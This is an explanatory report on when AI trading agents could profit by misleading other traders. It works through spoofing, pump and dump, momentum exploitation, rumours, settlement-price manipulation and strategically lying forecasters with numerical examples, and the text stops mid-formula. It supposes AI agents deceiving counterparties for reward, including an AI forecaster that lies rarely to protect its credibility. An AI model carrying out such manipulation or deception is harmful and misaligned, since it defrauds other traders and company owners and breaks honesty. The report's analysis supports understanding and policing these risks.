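# AI trading agents and the incentive to mislead other traders

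## How prices form in a market and how a trader can mislead others

An AI trading agent is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market, when, and at what price, without a person approving each order. Its developers usually judge it by how much money it makes. Traders ordinarily make money by forecasting prices better than others do. But prices depend on what traders believe, so an agent could also profit by misleading other traders and trading on the price change their reactions cause. People have done this for a long time. Whether a program would start doing it without being told to is a newer question, and answering it requires some understanding of how prices form.

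### The order book

Most large exchanges run on a limit order book, which is a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, report that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, a talk at the US brokerage regulator FINRA, used this small example (read the prices as dollars; the top row holds the best price on each side):

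| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Sellers' price | Shares offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101.01 | 3 | 101.03 | 8 |
| 101.00 | 2 | 101.04 | 20 |
| 100.99 | 11 | 101.10 | 15 |
| 100.98 | 18 | 101.12 | 4 |

The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, here 101.01. The ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, here 101.03. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid price is the point halfway, 101.02, which people often use as "the price" of the share.

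Suppose someone now sends an order to buy 30 shares at up to 101.04. The exchange matches it with the cheapest offers, 8 shares at 101.03 and then 20 at 101.04. The buyer pays the prices on the waiting orders, even when the buyer's own limit is higher. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates this rule with an order for Microsoft shares. The two unfilled shares join the book as the new best bid at 101.04. The lowest ask is now 101.10, so the mid price has risen from 101.02 to 101.07. This five-cent change is the order's price impact. If thousands of shares had been waiting at each price, the same order would have moved the price very little. Traders call such a market liquid, meaning they can trade a lot quickly without moving the price far.

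One more rule matters a great deal later on: the owner of a waiting order can cancel it at any time before it fills.

### Why traders read one another

The fundamental value of a share is what it is worth given its future payments, and this can differ from its current price. Nobody can observe this value, but some people, whom economists call informed traders, know something about it that the price does not yet reflect. Noise traders trade for reasons unrelated to value, such as needing cash after losing a job, so their orders carry no information about it.

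A market maker is a trader, usually a firm, that continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the spread between its two prices. A customer who accepts one of those prices may know more than the market maker does. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that this risk alone produces a spread, even for a market maker with no costs and no profit.

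In a simplified example with invented numbers, a share is worth either 110 or 90, with equal odds. One trader in five knows which, and the other four buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 110, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6; if it is worth 90, the probability is 0.4. After receiving a purchase, the market maker should therefore raise the estimated probability of 110 from 0.5 to 0.6. The share is then worth 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102 on average, which is the lowest ask at which the market maker breaks even. The same calculation for a sale gives a bid of 98. After one purchase at 102, the bid rises to 100 and the ask to about 103.85. If the share is worth 110, informed traders keep buying and the quotes keep climbing towards that value. This is price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price towards what the asset is worth, given what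 traders know. Glosten and Milgrom proved that the market maker's estimate and the informed traders' estimate tend to converge in this way.

A trader can exploit this calculation because the market maker cannot tell which buyers belong to the informed fifth. A buyer who knows nothing raises the estimate from 100 to 102, just as an insider would.

Traders also read unfilled orders, which are useful evidence of where the price will go next. Gould and Bonart studied ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks throughout 2014. They measured the imbalance between the two queues at the front of the book, which is the number of shares wanted at the bid minus the number offered at the ask, divided by their sum. In the book above, that is (3 − 8) / (3 + 8), or about −0.45, a sign of selling pressure. In all ten stocks, the imbalance helped to predict whether the mid price would next go up or down. Compared with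 assuming no relationship, it improved forecasts of the direction by roughly 50 to 60 per cent for stocks under $50 and by 10 to 30 per cent for stocks above $100.

Other traders use less information. A momentum trader goes by the price itself, buying after it rises and selling after it falls. Many people also rely on news and what others post online. These habits are usually sensible, because most orders, trades and statements are what they appear to be.

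### Three channels of manipulation

Manipulation is moving a price by giving others a false picture of supply, demand or value. It can work through each kind of evidence traders use.

The familiar way to mislead other traders is to make false statements. In a pump and dump, for example, someone who owns shares in a small company falsely posts that a takeover is coming, other people buy and push up the price, and the owner sells to them.

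A manipulator can also mislead others just by trading. In the toy market, an uninformed trader could buy several times in a row, wait for momentum traders to mistake the price rise for news and buy too, and then sell to them. If nobody follows, the trader loses money, buying at 102 and selling at 100, because the sale cancels out the evidence from the purchase. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) showed that buying and selling alone can still be profitable, even among fully rational investors, provided they think the manipulator might be informed.

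The remaining way to mislead other traders is through displayed orders. Spoofing means displaying orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. In Wang's example, the spoofer adds an order to buy 200 shares at 101.00, where the book had shown 2. This raises the imbalance, calculated over all eight prices in the book, from −0.16 to +0.67. Traders who watch the whole book expect the price to rise and bid higher. The spoofer sells to them through a genuine order, then cancels the order for 200. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the false order sits one step below the best bid so that the spoofer has time to cancel it, since a seller would first have to fill the 3 shares at 101.01. The paper also reproduces an alleged case from the UK regulator's files in which a trader pushed the price down, bought, pushed it up and sold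 within 0.6 seconds.

A spoof order is a real offer until it is cancelled, and a quick enough seller could hold the spoofer to it. It misleads other traders through what they infer from it rather than through a false statement, so even a program that can only place and cancel orders can do this.

### How an AI agent comes to trade

Many trading agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, as used in a series of competitions with 200 participants. At each step, the agent receives a state made up of its cash, its holdings, current prices and some indicators, which comes to 181 numbers for a portfolio of 30 stocks. It then picks an action, which is how many shares of each stock to buy or sell, and receives a reward. The agent's policy, typically a neural network, gives the probability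 of each action in each state, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The reward in most of these contests was the change in what the agent owned:

reward = v(next step) − v(now), where v = cash + (price × shares held), summed over all stocks.

In the contest organisers' example, an agent holds 10 shares at $200 and buys 5 more for $1,000, after which the price rises to $201. Its cash falls by $1,000 and the value of its shares rises from $2,000 to $3,015, so the reward is 15. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula with five different learning algorithms. The agent receives the same reward whether the price rose because the company had a good quarter or because the agent's own orders misled other traders into thinking it had. Some developers subtract a penalty for risk, but this doesn't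 penalise the agent for misleading others.

A gap in the reward is not enough to produce manipulation, though. Agents of this kind often train on recorded prices, which do not react to their orders. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), an entry in a trading competition, explicitly assumes that the agent's actions do not affect future market states. An agent cannot learn from such training that its orders influence other traders. It could learn this in a simulated market where other traders respond, or by continuing to learn in a live market.

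A language-model agent instead uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions such as orders and messages. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), for example, a program sends the model a short text every five minutes with its cash, its positions, the best quotes and the time left, and the model replies with commands that place or cancel orders, or with none. Such a model may never have been trained on a trading reward, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Some of that writing presumably explains how to spoof a market or talk up a share, so the model would not need to discover either by accident. The two kinds of agent also overlap. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists language models that developers have tuned by reinforcement learning on trading results, including one whose reward is the realised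 return of its portfolio.

An agent's incentive to mislead can come from its training reward, as above, or from its owner's instructions. Those instructions may explicitly order it to spread a rumour, or may be as innocent as "maximise returns this week". *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where customers who put real cryptocurrency behind their agents steered them with sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, and with strategy notes in plain English.

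Competition between firms can also create an incentive to mislead, even when neither the reward nor the instruction is at fault. Investors move their money towards high returns, and firms copy the agents that earn them and retire the rest. Barton and colleagues observe that researchers, too, evaluate these agents largely by their place on a profit leaderboard over hours or days. If a few of the leaders got there by misleading other traders, this selection keeps them, even if nobody knows about the deception or wants it. The source of the incentive affects how to interpret an experiment. If an agent manipulates because it was instructed to, this shows that it can, but is only weak evidence that it would have done so for profit alone.

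### What "mislead" means for a program

In everyday speech, misleading someone usually means doing it on purpose. A trading program may have no purposes or beliefs in that sense, and researchers have not settled how far such words fit language models. The study of animal behaviour faces the same difficulty, and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts its solution, which is to define deception by what the behaviour does. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, gives a definition of this kind. A sender gives a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given the receiver's belief, and that belief does not match the sender's own. In spoofing, the signal is the bid for 200 shares, the belief is that demand is strong, the action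 is a purchase and the benefit is a better selling price.

That still requires the sender to have a belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) removes this requirement by treating anyone who acts as though a claim were true as accepting it. An algorithm then deceives if it leads a target to accept a false claim but does not itself act as though the claim were true. An agent that bids for 200 shares and withdraws the bid whenever a sale looks likely is not acting as though it wanted the shares. The same definition of acceptance applies to the victims, many of which are also programs. A forecasting algorithm can act as though demand were strong, and that is enough to move a price.

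In trading, an agent misleads others when its behaviour is profitable because it induces false beliefs, in this thin sense of "belief". This definition excludes honest mistakes, such as when an agent misjudges a share, buys it and leads others to misjudge it too, even if the agent happens to profit. *AI Deception* suggests checking whether the signal becomes more likely as its payoff rises, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether changing it changes what the receivers do. In a simulated market, one could also hide the order book from the other traders and retrain the agent. If the large cancelled orders disappear, they were probably profitable because of their effect on other traders.

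Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a deceptive-looking outcome does not establish a deceptive mechanism. For example, a system might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny it a quarter of the time. Anyone scoring the transcripts would record those cases as deception, even though nothing in the system connects the denial to the gain.

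This objection seems right about single transcripts. It is weaker against a definition that includes "because", because the coins produce false denials and false confessions equally often, and only the denials protect any profit. Shkolnikov's own test uses that comparison, checking whether the model favours falsehoods that protect profit over those that don't. Part of the objection remains, since a model can pass the test even if it took its goal from the prompt and its tactics from its training text. The functional definition therefore cannot settle whether deceiving people was the model's own idea. That question makes no difference to the trader who lost money, but it may matter to a court, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission defines manipulation as "intentional or willful conduct".

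Hiding what one knows is different from misleading. An informed trader who wants 10,000 shares will often buy them in small lots so that market makers are slow to notice. Other traders remain partly ignorant, but every purchase they see is genuine and moves the price towards the share's value. The same trader would be misleading them if, knowing the share was worth 110, he first sold some to make it look worth 90 and then bought. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, and *AI Deception* notes that functional accounts can also count strategic silence as deception.

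Collusion, by contrast, means that rivals keep profits above the competitive level by holding back from competing, with or without an agreement. In the toy market, competing market makers quote 98 and 102. If they all quote 96 and 104 instead, customers pay more, but everyone can see the quotes and nobody has to believe anything false about the share. Ren and colleagues therefore treat collusion and manipulation as separate problems of market conduct. Learning agents could earn high profits through either one, so it is impossible to tell from profits alone whether anyone was misled.

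## Economic models of when misleading other traders pays

In the simplest economic models, misleading others doesn't pay, because a trader who buys shares and then resells them loses money, as in the toy market above. Economists have found several exceptions, each of which needs an extra assumption about the market. They did not have AI traders in mind, so the remarks below on whether AI makes an assumption more or less likely to hold are inferences, not results from the papers.

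### How far an order moves the price

Most of this work builds on a model by Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. It has three kinds of traders. An insider knows exactly what a share is worth, noise traders buy or sell random amounts, and market makers trade with both. The market makers see only the net order flow, which is everyone else's purchases minus their sales, and cannot tell whose orders are whose. Because they compete with one another, they set the price equal to their best estimate of the share's value given that flow. Kyle showed that there is exactly one equilibrium in which the rules are straight lines, and in it

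price = p₀ + λ × (net order flow).

Here p₀ is what the market makers thought the share was worth before trading, and λ (lambda) is the price impact of each share. With a single round of trading,

λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ),

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's value, or roughly how far off the market makers' initial estimate tends to be, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order.

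Suppose the market makers start from a price of 100 dollars, σᵥ is 10 dollars and σᵤ is 5,000 shares. Then λ = 10 / 10,000 = 0.001, so every 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by a dollar. Kyle calls the inverse, 1,000 shares per dollar, the depth of the market. λ measures how much market makers infer from an order. It rises with how much an insider might know and falls as more random orders hide the insider's trades.

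The 2 in the formula comes from the insider's caution. An insider who knows the share is worth v and buys x shares expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx) × x, which is largest at x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. If the share is worth 110, the insider buys 5,000 shares, which raises the price to 105 on average, and makes 25,000 dollars. The market makers know that the insider trades 500 shares for each dollar of mispricing. They also know that the insider's orders vary as much as the noise traders' orders, so they attribute half of any net flow to each. If the net flow is 5,000 shares, they estimate that the insider bought 2,500, as the insider would if the share were worth 105. They therefore charge 105, in line with a λ of 0.001.

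As in the toy market, an uninformed purchase moves the price just as far as an insider's. The difficulty is profiting from it.

### Why buying and reselling normally loses money

In the same market, with a starting price of 100 dollars and a λ of 0.001, each trade fills at the price it produces. The random orders average zero, so this example omits them. An uninformed trader who buys 1,000 shares raises the price to 101 and pays 101,000 dollars. Selling the shares returns the price to 100 and brings in 100,000 dollars. The trader loses 1,000 dollars, or λx² for a purchase of x shares, so doubling the trade quadruples the loss. Holding the shares is no better, because they cost 101 dollars each and are worth 100 on average.

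*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) examines whether a cleverer sequence of trades could do better. It covers every possible round trip, meaning any series of purchases and sales that leaves the trader with the same holdings he started with. Its hypothetical trader has no opinion about whether a share is cheap but is "an excellent student of the relation between trades and price changes". This description fits a reinforcement-learning agent well, although the paper is not about one.

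Part of an order's price impact is lasting, and part is temporary and disappears when, for example, new offers replace the ones the order used up. Huberman and Stanzl's main result is that, if impact doesn't change over time and there are enough rounds of trading, profitable round trips are ruled out only by a lasting impact that is proportional to the size of the order and equal for purchases and sales. Kyle's pricing rule has this form, and its λ is almost constant over time. They used this to refute the economist Fischer Black's conjecture that uninformed traders could make money in Kyle's market by pretending to be informed.

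When the pattern fails, the trader can profit by misleading only the market makers. Suppose purchases raise the price by a dollar per 1,000 shares but sales lower it by only 50 cents. A single round trip of 1,000 shares still loses 500 dollars. But a trader who buys 1,000 shares four times, at 101, 102, 103 and 104, can then sell them in four equal lots at 103.50, 103, 102.50 and 102, for a gain of 1,000 dollars.

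*Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) gives a plausible reason for this kind of asymmetry. People who buy for reasons unrelated to value can usually choose when to buy, so they cluster at times when they are least likely to be trading against someone informed. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so purchases move the price more than sales do.

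A trader can also profit if the market becomes deeper between buying and selling. If the trader buys 1,000 shares at 101 and another 1,000 at 102, and the market then becomes so deep that a sale has no effect on the price, the trader can sell all 2,000 at 102 for a gain of 1,000 dollars. Kyle had already noticed this problem in his model with continuous trading. If depth ever increased, the insider could make unlimited profits by first pushing the price away from the share's value, so depth has to stay constant in equilibrium.

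The remaining possibility is that impact is not proportional to size. If one order for 1,000 shares moves the price less than ten orders for 100, a trader can profit by buying in small lots and selling in large ones. Several empirical studies have estimated curved impact. Huberman and Stanzl conclude that either these markets offered opportunities for manipulation or the studies misdescribed the impact, perhaps by confusing its lasting and temporary parts. How quickly the impact fades also matters. Gatheral (2009), in *Price manipulation in models of the order book*, reports that if impact decays exponentially, it must be proportional to size to rule out manipulation, but that if it decays more slowly, according to a power law, some curved shapes also rule it out.

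In Kyle's model, market makers know the true statistical relation between orders and value. An AI market maker that learns its pricing rule from data has only an estimate of that relation, so it could easily raise prices slightly more after purchases than it lowers them after sales, or adjust them less at some times of day. An AI trader would probably find such a flaw sooner than a person would, because it can try far more sequences of orders. With AI on both sides, the conditions that make round trips unprofitable therefore seem less likely to hold, at least until the market maker retrains. Fees and other trading costs would still exceed the profit from the smallest opportunities.

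The same goes for flaws that involve several assets. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, each purchase of share A raises A's price by a dollar and B's by 50 cents, while each purchase of B raises only B's price, by a dollar. A trader who trades one share at a time buys three of B and eight of A, then sells the three of B and then the eight of A. The trades in A lose 8 dollars and the trades in B gain 9. Few people would think of this, but an agent that trades 30 stocks has 435 pairs in which it could find something similar by chance.

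### Followers

Huberman and Stanzl assume that other traders' orders do not depend on what the trader does. Misleading other traders is profitable largely because this is often false. Suppose that others see the price rise and buy 1,500 shares before the trader sells:

| Step | Price afterwards | Trader's cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trader buys 1,000 shares | 101.00 | −101,000 |
| Followers buy 1,500 shares | 102.50 | no change |
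| Trader sells 1,000 shares | 101.50 | +101,500 |

The trader makes 500 dollars. In general, someone who buys x shares pays p₀ + λx for each and, if followers buy F shares in between, sells them at p₀ + λF. So

profit = λx(F − x).

The trader loses money unless the followers buy more shares than the trader did. If the followers' purchase, F, is fixed at 1,500 shares, the trader earns the most by buying half that many, 750, for a profit of $562.50.

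The followers lose much more than the trader gains. If each share is worth 100 dollars, they lose 3,750 dollars by buying 1,500 shares at 102.50 each. Only 500 dollars of this goes to the trader, and the other 3,250 goes to the market makers, who sold to the followers at the inflated price but did nothing to mislead anyone.

Whether this works depends on why other investors would follow the buyer. The rational investors in Allen and Gale's model do so because the buyer may be informed. As a rough example, simpler than their model, suppose a share is worth 105 on average after an informed trader buys 1,000 shares, and 100 after an uninformed one does. If half of such buyers are informed, the share is worth 102.50 on average, and investors will buy 1,500 shares before the price reaches that level, as in the table. If only 30 per cent are informed, investors stop at 101.50, after 500 shares,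 and an uninformed buyer loses 500 dollars. An uninformed buyer profits only if more than 40 per cent of such buyers are informed.

The key assumption is therefore that there are enough genuine insiders for the manipulator to pass as one. Huberman and Stanzl add that traders in Allen and Gale's model can trade only limited amounts. Without such a limit, a trader who found a profitable manipulation would want to repeat it on an ever larger scale, and the market could not reach an equilibrium.

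AI traders probably make this assumption easier to satisfy at first. If more of the large orders in a market come from programs that have analysed a company thoroughly, other traders have more reason to follow large orders, and an uninformed program benefits from those programs' reputation by placing similar ones. Better pattern recognition makes this imitation harder, since informed and uninformed buyers may trade slightly differently, but the manipulator can copy the informed buyers' habits.

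Momentum traders buy simply because the price has risen. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) found in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* that well-informed speculators can earn more by buying early and letting momentum traders push the price further than by trading against them. Economists had usually supposed that speculators would trade against momentum traders and so calm the market.

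Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model in a simple form. Ordinary investors sell *a* shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds their estimate of value. Momentum traders buy *b* shares for every dollar by which the price has just risen. When speculators learn of news that adds Δ dollars to the share's value, the price rises by

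Δ × a / (a − b).

If *a* is 1,000, *b* is 500 and the news adds one dollar to the share's value, the price rises from 100 to 102. At that price, momentum traders want 500 × 2 = 1,000 shares, and ordinary investors, who think the share is overpriced by a dollar, will sell them that many. Speculators push the price to 102 as soon as they hear the news, because anyone who could still buy for less would expect a profit. Without speculators, the price would rise only to 101.

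The speculators in this model trade on genuine news, so they don't mislead anyone about its direction. But momentum traders look only at the price, so a purchase with no news behind it would also make them buy. In the running example, suppose momentum traders buy 600 shares for each dollar of the latest rise. The trader's purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by a dollar, so they buy 600. That raises the price by another 60 cents, so they buy 360, then 216, and so on, for a total of 1,500. If the trader waits until this buying ends before selling, the profit is 500 dollars, as before. If momentum traders bought only 400 shares per dollar, they would buy 667 in total and the trader would lose 333 dollars. The trader breaks even when they buy 500 shares per dollar, so that each price rise causes another half as large.

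Profiting from momentum traders therefore requires many of them, and it requires that nobody sells to them too soon. Arnold and Brunner found that the second condition fails easily. They added another trading date after the momentum traders have bought, and let the momentum traders react only to the most recent price change. Speculators can then sell to them and buy back at the same price a moment later without risk. The price goes to 101 and stays there. In this version, the price overshoots only when there are no speculators, reaching 101.50.

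It is unclear how much AI trading resembles momentum trading. *When Overconfident Traders Meet Feedback Traders* (Boco, Germain and Rousseau, 2016) simply assumes that it does, and uses momentum traders to represent computer-based trading. This seems fair for agents trained on recorded prices, which can learn that price rises tend to continue without ever encountering a rise that someone created to sell to them. If many developers train on the same few years of data, their agents may also buy at the same moment, which makes F larger. Agents that have trained against other learning agents are less likely to be so easy to mislead.

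### Rumours

A trader can also attract followers by sharing tips, but anyone who hears a stock tip from a stranger should wonder why the stranger is sharing it. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) offers an explanation using a version of Kyle's model in which an informed investor has limited money to invest.

Suppose this investor learns that a share trading at 100 is worth more, and can afford only 1,000 shares. She buys them at 101 and then posts that the share is undervalued, without saying by how much. Her followers know that such posts are usually right. They buy 3,000 shares, which takes the price to 104. If the share is worth 110, she keeps hers. If it is worth only 102, she knows that the price has overshot, so she sells at 103 and makes 2,000 dollars, twice what she would have made by waiting for the price to settle at 102. (The numbers are invented, but the sequence is Van Bommel's.)

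She has told no lies. Her followers lose money when the share is worth 102 and make money when it is worth 110. On average they profit, and the noise traders lose. She exploits the vagueness of the tip, since only she knows when the price has gone too far.

This model explains why anyone would listen to a liar. An investor who owns the share but knows nothing can post the same words as an informed one and sell to the same followers. This works only if most rumours contain some truth, and there is evidence that quite a few do. HEC Paris' *Why Investors Trade Unverified Rumors* reports that a surprisingly large fraction of takeover rumours are followed by a bid. Its explanation, which is close to Van Bommel's, is that an investor who knows something about a company's long-term prospects but has to sell soon wants everyone else to know it too, so that the price rises before the sale.

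AI probably weakens this assumption. Gelsomini, who re-examined Van Bommel's scheme in 2024, doubts that it is easy to carry out today, because so many online rumours come from people with no real information. The more of these rumours there are, the less readers can learn from any one rumour, and the price may no longer overshoot. In the example, if followers decide that only one post in three is based on real information and buy a third as many shares, F falls to 1,000 and the gain from reselling vanishes. A language model can produce stock tips at almost no cost, so if agents all try this scheme, they may soon make it unprofitable for each other.

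Gelsomini's argument depends on readers noticing the decline in quality. Some readers will be language-model agents that take in hundreds of posts an hour and may not discount them properly. A single agent can also write posts in many voices, so that one rumour looks like several independent ones. False rumours could therefore work better in the short run than the argument implies.

### Contracts that pay according to the price

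The trader does not need followers if he also owns something whose payoff depends on the share price. The main example is a cash-settled contract, in which the two sides exchange money instead of delivering the underlying good. Zhang (2019) explains in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* that the payoff of such a contract depends on a benchmark calculated from the prices at which people trade that good.

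Suppose the trader holds N contracts, each of which pays the difference between the share price on a certain day and 100 dollars. Just before the benchmark is set, he buys x shares. This raises the payoff of every contract by λx. Afterwards he sells the shares, and loses λx² on them as usual. So

profit = λx(N − x).

A trader who holds 5,000 contracts and buys 1,000 shares gains $5,000 on the contracts and loses $1,000 on the shares, for a profit of $4,000. Buying 2,500 shares would raise the profit to $6,250. The formula is the same as the one for followers, with N in place of F, but the trader can choose N and not F.

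*Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1992) showed that uninformed investors can profit this way on average, although competition among manipulators erodes the profit. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) reports that in 2013 India's securities regulator identified a case in which someone had allegedly manipulated the settlement price of single-stock futures the previous September.

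This is possible because the trader can buy the contracts before their price reflects the manipulation he plans. But buying contracts also raises their price. If each one raises it by κ dollars, then N of them cost κN² more than they are worth without manipulation, while the best share purchase earns λN²/4. The scheme therefore pays only if κ is less than a quarter of λ, so the contract market has to be more than four times as deep as the share market. Derivative markets can be very large. Zhang puts interest-rate derivatives alone at over 100 trillion dollars, measured by the sums on which the payments are calculated.

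Whether this involves deception depends on why the price rises, since the contract pays out whatever anyone believes. In Kyle's market it does, because the price rises only when market makers mistake the purchase for a sign of inside knowledge. But if the price rises because the trader has used up all the cheap offers in a thin order book, nobody has to believe anything false. The person on the other side of the contract loses the same amount either way.

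This is probably the easiest of these schemes for a learning agent to discover, though an agent that can trade only shares cannot use it. The agent only has to learn that its account grows when it buys shares shortly before settlement. It doesn't have to know that other traders have beliefs, or wait to see whether they react. The reward described earlier, the change in the total value of what the agent owns, counts the gain on the contracts in full. AI does not obviously change the relative depth of the two markets, but it increases the number of traders who can notice the difference, since a program can easily hold thousands of contracts and trade the underlying shares.

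### Prices that change what a company does

In every model so far, the trader changes what people think a share is worth but not its actual value. Goldstein and Guembel (2008) drop this assumption in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*. Managers sometimes learn from their own company's share price, because investors may know things about competitors or future demand that the managers don't. A trader who drives down the price can therefore lead managers to abandon a good project, which reduces the company's value.

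This example of their model uses invented numbers. A company's existing business is worth 95 dollars a share. It can also invest in a project that will add 30 dollars a share or lose 20, with equal odds. The project adds 5 on average, so the share starts at 100 and the manager will go ahead unless bad news turns up. A speculator has an even chance of knowing how the project will turn out. In each of two trading rounds, the speculator can buy or sell 1,000 shares, and a noise trader buys 1,000, sells 1,000 or does nothing, with equal odds. Market makers and the manager see only the total of their orders.

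Suppose the speculator has no news but sells short, which means borrowing shares to sell in the hope of buying them back for less. Two times in three, the total shows that he is not buying. He must then have either bad news or no news, so on average the project is not worth doing. The manager cancels it, the price drops straight to 95, and the speculator gains nothing.

One time in three, the noise trader happens to buy, which hides the sale, and the speculator gets about 101.70 a share. The price is above 100 because market makers expect the second round of trading to help the manager avoid a bad project. The speculator knows it won't, since he has no information to reveal. He now sells another 1,000 shares. Two times in three, this gets the project cancelled, the share falls to 95, and he makes about 6.70 on each of the first 1,000. Otherwise the project goes ahead and he makes about 1.70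 on each. Averaged over all cases, selling without any information earns him about 1,700 dollars.

The company's owners pay for some of this. When the speculator is uninformed, his first sale cuts the project's chance of going ahead from one in three to one in nine, costing the owners about $1.11 a share on average.

The scheme requires a manager who will cancel the project when people sell. Goldstein and Guembel show that this happens if

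α > 2V / (V + D),

where α is the probability that the speculator is informed, V is the project's average value and D is how far a good or bad outcome lies from that average. In the example V is 5 and D is 25, so α has to exceed one third. Projects that are barely worth doing and very uncertain are the most vulnerable. If the manager already knows how the project will turn out, an uninformed speculator never trades in the first round.

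The scheme also works only by selling. An uninformed speculator could buy shares and trick a company into a project it should have rejected, but the project would reduce the value of his shares. The manipulator also has to be a trader who often has information and can tell when he doesn't. Traders who are never informed lose money if they try the scheme, because they sometimes sell when the speculator has good news and is buying.

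A capable AI trader might fit that description well. If such traders come to know more about companies than managers do, α rises, and managers have better reason to act on what they infer from market prices. Managers will also have AI tools, so they may have less need for the information in prices. But sometimes a bank or another lender makes the decision, and Goldstein and Guembel expect the effect to be especially strong for companies that depend on outside finance, so these companies seem most at risk.

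The speculator in this model acts alone. *Trading Frenzies and Their Impact on Real Investment* (2014) considers many speculators who have some information in common, such as a rumour. If selling cuts a company off from new capital, each speculator profits more by selling when the others do, so they give the common information too much weight. The result can resemble a bank run, with a falling price, no new investment and a real loss of value. The paper compares this to the attacks by short sellers on Overstock.com in 2005 and on Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008. Trading agents built on the same language model and reading the same news would probably have unusually similar information, including the same mistakes, so a manipulator who can fool one of them may be able to fool most of them at once.

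## Economic models of competition, suspicion and price accuracy

Traders who keep losing money to manipulators will eventually adapt, perhaps by ignoring tips, giving less weight to displayed orders or paying for their own information. Other traders may notice the opportunity and start manipulating too. In most of the models below, suspicion reduces the gain from misleading others without removing it.

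### Forecasters who sometimes lie

Benabou and Laroque (1992) showed in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* that an opportunistic forecaster with inside information can manipulate prices repeatedly without readers ever being certain of it. Even honest forecasters with inside information are sometimes wrong, so a lie looks like an honest mistake. Readers may therefore keep listening to a forecaster who lies, even though that forecaster will be wrong more often than an honest one.

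In an invented example, a share is worth either 110 or 90 dollars, with equal odds, and a forecaster sees evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. An honest forecaster always reports what the evidence indicates, while an opportunist reports the opposite half the time and so is right only half the time. Readers think there is an 80 per cent chance that this forecaster is honest.

If he forecasts 110, readers expect him to be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, and the price goes to 104.80. Suppose he is an opportunist whose evidence pointed to 90. He thinks the share is worth 94 on average, so he expects to make 10.80 on each share he sells short. If he had told the truth, the price would have fallen to 95.20 and he would have expected to make only 1.20 per share.

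The forecast then turns out to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is honest is now

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

The forecaster has lost some credibility, but his next forecast of 110 will still raise the price to about 103.70. Two correct forecasts in a row will bring readers' trust back to 80 per cent. If honest forecasters were never wrong, a single mistake would have revealed that he was dishonest.

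Readers come to distrust a forecaster who keeps lying half the time. After ten correct forecasts and ten wrong ones, they think there is only a 4 per cent chance that he is honest. An opportunist who lies one time in ten is much harder to catch, because he is right 74 per cent of the time. Even readers who know how often opportunists lie would give him a 78 per cent chance of being honest after 15 correct forecasts and 5 wrong ones.

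An AI agent that publishes forecasts and trades on them would therefore do best to lie rarely, when it has the most to gain. It could calculate more precisely than a person how much each lie would damage its credibility, and it could open a new account once readers stopped believing it, although readers may learn to distrust new accounts. A forecaster who cannot trade has much less reason to lie, and Benabou and Laroque conclude that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders when honesty is hard to verify.

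### False orders that everyone expects

*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows that spoofing can persist even if the market maker knows exactly how common it is.

The model extends Glosten and Milgrom's. A share is worth either $110 or $90. Traders arrive one at a time over two rounds, and in the paper's numerical illustration 70 per cent of them know the value while the rest buy or sell at random. Most traders get only one chance to trade, and 60 per cent of the time they have to cancel their order for an innocent reason. The other 30 per cent can act in both rounds, and all of them spoof, which here means placing an order, cancelling it and then trading in the opposite direction.

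A trader who simply buys pays 107. A spoofer who wants to buy first places and cancels an order to sell. The market maker then sees a cancelled sale followed by a purchase, which could have come from one spoofer or from two honest traders. If it was a spoofer, the purchase is as informative as any other, and the share is worth 107 on average. If it was two honest traders, their orders point in opposite directions and cancel out, so the share is worth 100. The probability that it was a spoofer is

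β / (β + ½(1 − β)γ(1 − α²)),

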